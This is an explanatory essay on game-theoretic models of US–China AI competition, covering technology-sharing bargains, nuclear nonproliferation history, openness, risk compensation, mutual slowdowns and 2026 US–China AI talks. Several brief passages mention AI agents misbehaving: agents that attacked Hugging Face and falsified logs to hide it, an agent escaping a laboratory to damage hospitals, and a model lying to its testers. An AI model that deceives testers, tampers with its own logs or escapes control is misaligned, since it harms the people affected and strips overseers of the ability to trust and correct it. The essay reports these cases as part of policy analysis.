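The United States could offer to share some of its technology with China if China stays out of the race, rather than rely on chip controls. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to work out when such a bargain could last without a higher authority to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The paper is preliminary, and its model is far simpler than the real rivalry.

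### The rules of the game

Two states have each made a number of AI discoveries, and the leader has made more than the laggard. In each period:

- Both states choose whether to do research, which costs 1.
- Each state that does research has some chance of making a discovery. It also has some chance of causing a failure, such as an accident, and a failure hurts both states.
- If a discovery takes a state past a certain threshold, that state has "transformative AI" and wins. Nobody knows in advance where the threshold is. The winner gets a prize in every later period, the loser suffers a loss in every later period, and neither can do anything more.
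- If nobody has won, the state that is ahead can share some or all of its extra discoveries.

Discoveries are also useful before anyone wins the race. If only one state has a discovery, it gets the whole benefit in every period, but if two states have it, each gets half. The leader therefore gives up half the benefit when it shares a discovery. But the leader has already tested what it shares, so the laggard can use it without causing failures.

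Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so a leader that starts two discoveries ahead stays two ahead. The leader doesn't have to share anything when it passes the threshold. If either state breaks the bargain, both permanently go back to racing.

The leader is certain to win, and the laggard receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting. The leader doesn't slow down, so the bargain ends the competition without delaying transformative AI much. Stafford and Trager leave out how carefully the leader tests its work, but they expect a state with no competitor would feel less pressure to cut corners.

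### Why a gap of two works and a gap of three doesn't

In one of the paper's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery in each period. Each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of passing the threshold. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period in total, and failures from either state's research reduce both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per period. The winner gets 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Both states value a gain in the next period at 95% of the same gain now.

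At that rate, receiving 1 per period forever, starting next period, is worth 19 today (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Half of a discovery's benefit is 0.45 per period, which is worth 8.55 today. A laggard with a 40% chance of making a discovery can therefore expect 3.42 from a period of research. This exceeds the combined cost of 1 for the research and 0.25 for the failures it may cause, so the laggard would do research even if it had no hope of winning.

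| Leader's head start | Laggard's chance of winning a race | What the laggard prefers | What the leader prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | To race | To share |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | To stay out | To share |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | To stay out | To keep its discoveries |

A laggard that is one discovery behind stays in the race because its chance of winning is too good to give up. If it is two behind, that chance is worth less than what it would save on research and failures by dropping out.

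The leader is tempted to keep a new discovery and share nothing, which would be worth 8.55 to it. If it did this with a head start of two, it would begin a race three discoveries ahead and have a 17% chance of losing, which is enough to make it share. With a head start of three, it would begin the race four ahead and have only about a 12% chance of losing, so it keeps the discovery.

The bargain therefore works only at a gap of two. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect", because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. They find that it occurs when discoveries come quickly, each one is unlikely to pass the threshold, an ordinary discovery brings a moderate benefit, and winning matters a great deal.

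The last condition is needed because the leader shares only out of fear of losing. Surprisingly, higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier. If the harm from losing in the example falls from 4 to 1, then whatever the gap between them, the laggard will stay out of the race in return for technology but the leader won't share it, so no bargain is possible.

Roussel and colleagues found that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. A pause requires both states to stop, and a smaller advantage makes each more willing to do so. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, by contrast, the leader continues and has to share technology in return for the laggard's restraint. A promise that whoever wins will treat the loser well could therefore help sustain a pause but remove the leader's reason to share technology beforehand.

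A bargain is also impossible, whatever the gap between leader and laggard, if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough. The leader then gains too much by keeping its discoveries to itself, and the laggard gains too much by making its own.

### When a big lead is enough

Supporters of exclusion hope that a rival that falls far enough behind will give up. This can happen in the model if ordinary discoveries aren't worth much. Suppose the benefit in the example were 0.2 per period instead of 0.9. A laggard with no hope of winning would gain 0.76 on average from a period of research, at a cost of 1.25, so it would stop even if the leader shared nothing.

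The risk of accidents gives a leader another reason to share its technology, even when it is far ahead. If accidents from the laggard's experiments could harm the leader enough, the leader would supply the laggard with tested technology just to stop the experiments.

The first of these routes looks doubtful for AI. Because AI is already useful to businesses and armed forces, China would have good reasons to keep developing it even if it were certain that the United States would reach transformative AI first. The second route depends on how much American leaders fear an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

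The real American lead is about eight months, by one official estimate. Nobody can say whether that is too small, too large or about right for a bargain, because nobody knows how many discoveries could be made in eight months or how much either government values winning.

### Why not just pay the rival to stop?

Paying the laggard to stop racing seems simpler than sharing technology with it, and the money wouldn't help it build anything dangerous. But the laggard would fall further behind while the leader was paying it.

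Suppose a laggard would give up racing once it was ten discoveries behind. The leader pays it to do no research, and the gap grows. When the gap reaches ten, the leader can stop paying, because the laggard will no longer race. The laggard expects this, so it races at a gap of nine, its last chance. The leader expects that in turn, so it has no reason to pay at a gap of eight. The same reasoning applies at seven, six and so on, so the two cannot agree at any gap.

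One large payment at the start doesn't solve this, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the gap constant. The laggard can always threaten to resume the race, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing.

Payments work in some versions of the model, including some where sharing fails. If discoveries are rare, for example, the gap grows so slowly that the laggard can expect many years of payments. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far away.

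In the model, a laggard that has done no research for years can immediately resume it at full strength. A real country would lose experienced researchers and might stop building data centres. RAND has modelled how a lead in AI technology can widen gaps in hardware and in how much each country uses AI, until the rival can no longer compete effectively. If that happened, China might be only two discoveries behind but need years to resume the race. The United States could then stop sharing with little risk.

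### Cheating on the bargain

Stafford and Trager conclude that neither state needs to monitor the other perfectly. In one variation, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. It can't openly use what it discovers, and any failure it causes would reveal the research. Secret research is sometimes worth the risk, and a leader that expects it won't share. But if the threshold is probably far away, or if failures are common or damaging, the laggard does better to save its money and accept what the leader shares.

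In another variation, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader has to share something on a fixed schedule, say every five periods. But a run of bad luck could leave the leader with nothing new to share. The laggard couldn't tell that from cheating, so the bargain would collapse even though nobody had broken it.

Governments would also have to agree on what counts as one discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or release particular advances on a schedule. A rule based on dates would be simple, but it would force the leader to share everything it had found by then, however dangerous.

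### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, less than a year after it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed a bargain over nuclear technology. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, called for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining uranium to making bomb material, and would spread the technology's peaceful benefits. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the control system was working, and no country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

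The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before international control began. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the period from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. They find that even radical schemes for international control can win broad support, though that support may be weak or insincere.

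Stafford and Trager's model suggests a reason for the failure. The Soviet Union would have had to hand over its uranium and open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. If the United States had then backed out, the Soviet Union would already have given up its means of enforcing the agreement and would have had to resume the race from a worse position.

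But Stalin might have rejected any plan. His scientists were already working on a bomb with the help of stolen American secrets, and he had little reason to accept second place when he expected to catch up soon. In the model's terms, the laggard may have been too close behind for sharing to stop the race.

### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953 Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that nuclear powers share material and knowledge for peaceful purposes, an approach known as Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. American officials hoped to gain influence as well as goodwill. In a report from that year, quoted in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), the National Security Council expected American leadership in peaceful technology to make other countries more willing to accept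 safeguards, meaning checks that they weren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

Early recipients of this help usually promised to use it peacefully, but they didn't have to give up nuclear weapons altogether. In 1974, India set off its first nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States.

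The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange more explicit. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to countries without them. Many of those countries objected to a treaty that let five powers keep their weapons and gave everyone else nothing in return. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some of the objectors could build a bomb within ten years.

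The superpowers revised the draft. Article III made countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections, but required that the inspections not hold back their economic or technological development. Article IV committed all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968.

Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. The superpowers offered help because several countries were worryingly close to building a bomb, and most countries accepted because they were too far from one to expect to gain much by racing. In 1963, John F. Kennedy warned that there might soon be many more nuclear powers. About 40 countries now have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

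Civilian help wasn't the only reason for that. Japan and West Germany had American protection, which made a bomb of their own less necessary. Dane Swango, whose research Stafford and Trager discuss, argues that the United States didn't feel obliged to help countries just because they had signed the treaty, and that it also shared technology with some that hadn't. But Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of help persuaded some countries to join, particularly after India's nuclear explosion, when most suppliers began to require membership.

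The treaty is also a poor guide to a bargain between the two strongest rivals, because the United States and the Soviet Union made their deal with weaker countries, many of them allies, while both kept building weapons. Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, China, like West Germany, would give up the most powerful version of a technology while the United States kept it, but China wouldn't have an American promise of defense.

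### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) argues that peaceful nuclear cooperation has spread nuclear weapons. He compared countries using a dataset of more than 2,000 agreements in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. Countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. Even help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, increased the risk.

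He thinks help tempts governments to build a bomb by making one cheaper. A government that would never start a bomb program from scratch might start one in a crisis if it already had trained physicists and a reactor. But the desire for a bomb could also come before the help, because a government that secretly wants one has good reason to ask for training and reactors.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as his article. Kroenig's research concerns a narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive, meaning bomb designs and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. He found that countries that got sensitive help were more likely to get nuclear weapons.

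Miller asked whether nuclear power itself leads to weapons. He looked at countries year by year from 1954 to 2000 and counted how often they began pursuing a bomb. The number of programmes below comes from multiplying his rates by the years he observed.

| Country's situation | Country-years observed | Weapons programmes begun | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
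| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Nuclear power looks slightly reassuring if we count only working reactors, but dangerous if we include those under construction. Just three weapons programmes account for the difference. The four countries in the third row include Iran, which had stopped work on its reactor when it began to pursue a bomb.

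Countries that can build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. When Miller took this into account, countries with a reactor operating or under construction had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Having an industrial economy multiplied the odds by about seven. He acknowledges that an effect is hard to detect statistically because countries so rarely start weapons programmes, so his results are stronger evidence that the danger is not large than that there is none.

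Countries with nuclear power that tried to build a bomb weren't clearly more likely to succeed than those without it. Since 1954, four of the nine with a power programme have succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one.

Miller gives two reasons why nuclear power might discourage weapons even though it teaches skills useful for making them. Foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies watch power programmes, so a government that wants a secret bomb may be better off without such a programme. Iraq in the 1980s, North Korea and Israel hid important parts of their weapons work without using a power programme as cover. A country with reactors also has more to lose from sanctions, because most reactors need imported fuel and parts. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power plants, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

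Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a reactor. These countries might have gained knowledge and trained staff without coming to depend on foreign fuel. Help is probably safest when the recipient needs ongoing supplies that the provider can cut off, and most dangerous when it leaves behind skills that nobody can take back.

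American policy has drawn a similar distinction. The United States sells reactors, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), it has tried to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology even from its closest partners. In 2004 George W. Bush asked the main nuclear suppliers to stop selling this technology to countries that didn't already have it, but they couldn't agree.

### Does AI have a civilian part?

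The nuclear bargain can draw a fairly clear line between reactors and the enrichment and reprocessing technology that can produce material for a bomb. Fuel for most power reactors contains no more than about 5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a uranium bomb typically needs about 90%. A country can run a power station for decades without being able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

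General-purpose AI has no such boundary. A model that finds software flaws for a hospital's engineers can also find them for an attacker, and the chips that trained it could train a more dangerous one. The United States could still offer China several kinds of AI technology, but each has a drawback.

Narrow tools, such as systems that forecast the weather or read X-rays, would be fairly safe to share. But offering them would give China little reason to stop racing, because it can make them itself.

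Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that the United States could let China use its best models over the internet without handing them over. As with reactor fuel, the supplier could cut off a customer that broke the rules. But in their model, this access would probably work more like money than like shared discoveries. China could use better AI every year while its own ability to build AI fell further behind, until it could no longer threaten to resume the race. Distillation would let China recover some of that ability, but the United States regards it as cheating.

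Sharing older general-purpose AI systems, along with the methods used to train them, would come closest to the bargain in the model. There, the leader shares earlier steps toward the same threshold rather than a separate civilian technology, and the bargain is safe only because the laggard remains behind. But the model has a single threshold, while real AI may become dangerous in several ways at different times. If a year-old system could already help terrorists make a biological weapon, sharing it would be dangerous even if the United States had something much better.

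Chinese companies might not be very interested in the finished models alone, since their own are only months behind. The training methods would be worth more to them, because a company that knew how a leading American laboratory had trained last year's model could skip many failed experiments.

Advanced chips would probably be the most attractive offer to China, and they would preserve its ability to resume the race, which the model requires. Inspectors could monitor the data centres that received American chips, much as the IAEA monitors reactors, to check that they weren't used for forbidden training. China could still use those chips for permitted work, freeing its own chips for a secret project. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with hidden plants, but those plants need uranium, whereas a hidden data centre needs only chips and electricity.

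Sharing only safety methods would be less risky, but they may be worth too little to persuade a country to give up frontier AI. The offers most likely to persuade China are also the ones that would help it most if it cheated. A bargain may still be possible, because the model allows for some cheating as long as secret research costs more than it is likely to gain. The laggard in the model accepts being second if it receives enough in return, but China's leaders might refuse to let the United States reach transformative AI first, whatever they were offered.

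## When openness, safety help and mutual slowdown calm a race

The United States and China could also cooperate without either giving away the ability to build more powerful AI. They could tell each other how far they have progressed, help each other prevent accidents, or slow down together. Each option requires less of the leader than sharing its discoveries in return for the rival's restraint, but each can also make a race more dangerous.

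### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use the case to show how ignorance of a rival's progress can lead a state to put speed before safety. If both sides had known how far apart they were, the Americans might have felt less need to hurry. But American investigators in Europe had found by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the United States continued its work anyway.

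Openness can also make a race worse, as Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman concluded in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses its level of safety. Being safer slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is also its chance of avoiding a disaster that would hurt everyone.

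Suppose there are two teams, each with a capability somewhere between 0 and 2. They can choose any level of safety from 0 to 1, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster then depends on what they know:

| What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

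When both sides' capabilities are public, the leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. If it leads by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.3, the laggard can win by taking almost no precautions. So the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it leads by 1 or more, it can take every precaution and still win. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the lead is less than 1 three-quarters of the time.

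In this model the team with the best performance always wins, which is unusual in research. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead allow for luck. They call a race *decisive* if a small advantage in performance makes victory very likely. Their measure of decisiveness, m, starts at 0 for a race that depends entirely on luck.

Consider two equal states that both take every precaution, so that each has a 50% chance of winning without a disaster. One of them thinks about reducing its safety from 1 to 0.8, which would improve its performance by 0.2:

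| Decisiveness (m) | Its new chance of winning | Its chance of winning without a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 48% |
| 10 | 88% | 70% |

Cutting corners on safety isn't worth it at a decisiveness of 2, but it is at 10, and both states have the same reason to do it. Each keeps lowering its safety level below the other's until both reach 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If one state were ahead by 1.5 instead, it could take every precaution and still be almost certain to win, even at a decisiveness of 10.

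Revealing capabilities therefore makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut corners on safety if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are safer overall when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except in very decisive races. Openness looks so bad in Armstrong's model because it represents the extreme case of a decisive race.

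Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the technology improves on an existing one, because researchers then know how to turn resources into progress. This fits AI, where companies have built better models by using more computing power. But a lead of a few months in ordinary AI products rarely drives a competitor out of business. The race may become decisive only if the first company to automate AI research can keep widening its lead.

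Hostility between rivals also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wide gap between rivals makes a race safer if they are not very hostile, but more dangerous if they are. A hostile laggard may gamble on an unsafe shortcut because it thinks losing would be almost as bad as a disaster. A large American lead may therefore fail to calm China, since the policies that widen the lead may also increase the hostility.

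The laggard's carelessness is worse if its experiments can cause a disaster even when it loses. For example, an AI agent that escaped from the laggard's laboratory could damage hospitals in the leading country. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take too few.

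The two governments already know a good deal about each other's released models, because anyone can test them, but much less about the models that companies haven't released. Publishing test results for unreleased models might reassure China if it has overestimated the American lead in secret work, or frighten it if the lead is larger than it thought. It could also frighten Americans who believe they are eight months ahead and learn that they are only two months ahead.

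Governments may not want to be open in any case. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier research on arms races that found states prefer to hide their strength to bargain better, even when secrecy makes war more likely. A laggard might want to look close behind to get a better deal, and a leader might want to look further ahead to discourage the laggard.

### Can safety help make a rival take more risks?

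An accident in a rival's laboratory could hurt everyone, which is a reason to share ways of preventing one. But the rival may then take more risks, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this *risk compensation*. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe apply the idea to rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022).

Imagine a state that can develop AI slowly, with a 4% chance of disaster, or quickly, with a 20% chance. It would accept up to 10 extra percentage points of risk for the sake of speed. Going fast would add 16 points, so it goes slowly. A rival then gives it a safeguard:

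| | Risk if slow | Risk if fast | What the state does | Risk it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 4% | 20% | Goes slowly | 4% |
| Safeguard that halves the risk | 2% | 10% | Goes fast | 10% |
| Safeguard that removes 90% of the risk | 0.4% | 2% | Goes fast | 2% |

The safeguard that halves the risk makes a disaster more likely, because the state now thinks speed is worth it. The much better safeguard also leads the state to speed up, but it cuts the risk enough that the world is still safer than before. So modest help can be more dangerous than no help or a great deal of help.

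A state that was already going as fast as it could would be unable to speed up, so even the modest safeguard would cut its risk from 20% to 10%. Help is therefore most likely to backfire with a government that is holding back because it fears an accident. If China and the United States are already racing nearly as fast as their chips allow, the danger of risk compensation should be fairly small.

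The risk that safety help will backfire is greater for decisions about where to use AI. A general who doesn't trust a targeting system may keep it away from the battlefield, but better tests might persuade him to deploy it. An army could then rely on AI in many more situations, including some the tests didn't cover.

Some safety methods also make AI more capable. Training models on people's judgements of their answers helped companies make chatbots refuse dangerous requests, but it also made the chatbots much more useful. Sharing such methods would bring back the problems of sharing capability.

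### Why some nuclear safety devices were easier to share

Nuclear powers have faced a version of this problem. Each wants its rivals' bombs to be safe from accidents, theft and rogue officers, but doesn't want to make them more useful in a war. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four cases: American help to the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan.

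In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with *permissive action links*, locks that prevent anyone from arming a bomb without a code. It wanted the Soviet Union to have them too. The basic idea was so simple that American officials could explain it in public and in conversation, and Soviet engineers could then build their own locks without seeing an American bomb.

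Later locks were much harder to share. They were part of the electronics inside a warhead, so explaining how to install one meant discussing how the warhead worked. Ding argues that sharing complex safety technology requires close contact between experts, which could expose secrets on both sides. Governments allow such contact only if they trust each other enough.

For a while after the Cold War, the United States and Russia trusted each other enough for scientists from their weapons laboratories to exchange visits and work together to protect nuclear material. China was interested in American help with its weapons in the 1990s, but the United States wouldn't share its weapon locks, and contacts between the two countries' laboratories ended after it accused China of spying in 1999. Pakistan later received equipment and training for guarding its weapons, though not the most advanced locks.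 Its officials worried that an American device might contain a hidden switch to disable the bombs.

Four cases can't prove that complexity made the difference. Russia in the 1990s was unusually open and short of money, while in Pakistan's case the United States was also trying to discourage other countries from building bombs. But the Soviet case is striking because the United States helped its main enemy at the height of the Cold War, and the help required sharing little more than an idea.

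AI safeguards also range from simple to complex. American officials could explain in an hour why a company should keep some test questions secret from the people who train its models, or why an AI agent shouldn't be able to edit the logs of its own actions. Chinese companies could apply both ideas without learning anything about American models. Finding out why a particular model lies to its testers is more like working on a warhead's electronics, because researchers may need access to the model itself.

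Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch would also apply to AI. A Chinese company might refuse to run American safety software that could send information abroad. It would have less reason to distrust a written description of a test, which its own engineers could turn into software.

### When does a slowdown pay?

Telling a rival about progress or safety doesn't require anyone to develop AI more slowly. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies would slow down without a government making them.

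In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 for a complete pause to 1 for racing. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Nothing bad can happen while both companies' AI stays within what society can handle safely. Once the more advanced company passes that limit, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits forever. *Pacing* means moving at speed g, exactly as fast as the limit.

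At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit by a proportion α each year, and its rival's progress lowers it by a smaller proportion β. Each company's profit therefore grows by α − β a year if both race, but by only g(α − β) if both pace.

The calculation is easiest if the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety. Pacing avoids that risk but costs the difference between the two growth rates. Joint pacing therefore pays at least as much as joint racing when:

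yearly risk ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose safety improves half as fast as AI can (g = 0.5), α is 10% and β is 6%. Profits grow by 4% a year if both companies race and 2% if both pace. The threshold is the difference between these rates, a 2% risk of disaster a year.

To see what this means in money, suppose also that the companies discount future profits by 10% a year. A stream of profit is then worth its current yearly amount divided by 10%, minus its growth rate, plus the yearly risk of losing it. Pacing is worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5 years of current profit. The value of racing depends on the risk:

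| Yearly risk of disaster | Value if both pace | Value if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| 2% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 3% | 12.5 | 11.1 |

At a risk of 1% a year, both companies earn more by racing, although that means nearly a 10% chance of disaster within ten years. They count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would be more willing to pace if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

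### Why companies might race anyway

The 2% threshold shows which outcome leaves the companies better off, but they may not reach it. If they are level and only one slows down, the other still takes AI past the safe limit, so the company that slowed down faces the same danger and earns less.

In the example, slowing down to the safe pace lowers a company's growth by (1 − g)α, or 5 percentage points a year. If its rival slows down too, the company regains 3 of those points because it faces weaker competition, for a net loss of 2. If the rival keeps racing, the company regains none. Racing therefore remains an *equilibrium* (neither company can do better by changing its strategy alone) until the yearly risk exceeds 5%.

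Between 2% and 5%, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the companies could get stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid, as in the stag hunt. Below 2%, two companies that start level at the safe limit can't sustain a permanent slowdown, at least if their strategies depend only on the current state of the race. Above 5%, racing no matter what is no longer an equilibrium, because a company that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if it expects its rival to race. It can keep the most advanced AI within the safe limit until its rival catches up.

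The companies can enforce the better outcome themselves by threatening to race forever if either one breaks the agreement. That threat is believable in the range where racing is an equilibrium, because a company that expects its rival to race will want to race too. But the punishment is extremely harsh, and a false report of cheating could start a race nobody wanted. Companies or governments that relied on this threat would therefore need a way to clear up mistakes.

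A slowdown also has to begin early enough. If AI is already beyond what society can handle, the companies have to stop completely and wait for safety to catch up. During that wait they get no growth and face the same danger as before. In the example, they would wait at most about 2.6 years before preferring to race on if the yearly risk is 3%, and almost six years if it is 5%.

The example also shows how safety help can backfire. If racing carried a risk of 3% a year, the companies would gain by pacing. If a new safeguard halved that risk to 1.5%, they would gain by racing instead, and the yearly risk they took would rise from zero to 1.5%.

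Help that speeds up safety research instead lowers the threshold for pacing. If safety improved at three-quarters of AI's top speed rather than half, the threshold would fall from 2% to 1%, because companies that stayed within the safe limit would give up less growth. So in this model it is better for rivals to help each other move the safe limit forward than to make passing it less dangerous. Real safety research may do both.

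### What if progress is hidden?

AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by letting each company see its rival's progress only after a delay. A company can then break an agreement and build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even after the rival starts racing too.

How much delay an agreement can survive depends on how dangerous racing is. With the same numbers as before, the longest delay would be:

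| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |

A few months of secrecy are enough to ruin the agreement when pacing is only slightly better than racing, but the companies can tolerate years of it when pacing is much better. These periods would be shorter if being ahead brought larger rewards than the model allows.

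Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing independent evaluators inside the companies. This is also the first step in Amodei's plan for slowing down. An evaluator who saw a company's unreleased models could report a sudden jump in their abilities months before the public noticed it.

Openness calms the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model because competitors can change speed at any time, so each can reward the other's restraint and punish its cheating. It makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model, where competitors choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them cut corners. Openness about progress is therefore much safer as part of an agreement to slow down than in place of one.

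### Would it work for governments?

Fudenberg and Koh model companies that care about profit. They think their results might also apply to the competition between the United States and China, but governments differ from companies in some ways that should make them more willing to slow down and others that should make them less willing. A government has reason to care about its citizens' lives as well as its companies' profits, which should make it more willing.

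However, the race in the model has no finish line. A company that falls behind earns less but stays in business, although it can catch up only if the leader slows down. If American or Chinese leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the other, falling behind could mean losing everything. A country that cheated on a slowdown could then gain far more than a few years of higher profit, and the other might have no chance to punish it.

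Governments might also disagree about the risk. If the Chinese government thought racing carried a 4% yearly risk of disaster and the American government thought it was 1%, China might want a slowdown while the United States refused one. They couldn't settle the disagreement by experiment, because nobody can observe the yearly risk of a disaster that hasn't happened. Smaller accidents are some of the best evidence available, so both governments have a reason to tell each other about them.

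### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They settled more of the details when Xi visited Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports three results from a White House fact sheet:

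- The two sides would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term.
- A US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue would discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November.
- The governments would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The agreement left open which incidents would be serious enough to report, and what each side would have to tell the other.

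Three experts told VOA what kinds of AI incidents the governments might warn each other about. Paul Triolo expected warnings when an AI agent broke into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

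A hotline is useful only if its operators know about serious incidents, and Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a system that requires its own AI companies to report them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, so even the company that built them may not know at first that it has something to report.

In November, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen and agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions", which doesn't rule out autonomy in smaller ones. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement.

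Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. The Chinese armed forces want AI partly to make decisions faster than their enemies. An officer who has ten seconds to approve an attack takes part in the decision but may not have time to question the recommendation.

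Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would also "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a change from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the joint guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

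The November meeting produced a spoken understanding about weapons and a promise of further rules, but no known timetable for either. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times that the two governments might start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Would the incident channel calm the race?

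The incident channel avoids much of the danger in Armstrong's model because it would reveal accidents rather than overall progress. Some danger remains, because a warning about a new kind of break-in would reveal that an American company had an agent capable of it. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

The most obvious use of a hotline between governments is to keep an accident from looking like an attack. If an agent built by an American company disabled a Chinese hospital's computers, American officials could call within an hour to tell Chinese officials what had happened and how to stop it. But a government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so the officials receiving the call would need evidence, such as the agent's logs, before they believed it.

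Warnings could also change how dangerous each government thinks AI is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk makes pacing more attractive. If accident reports convinced both governments that the risk was 3% a year instead of 1%, they could begin to see a slowdown as a gain rather than a sacrifice. That would take many honest reports, and each government might prefer to hide accidents that made its own companies look careless.

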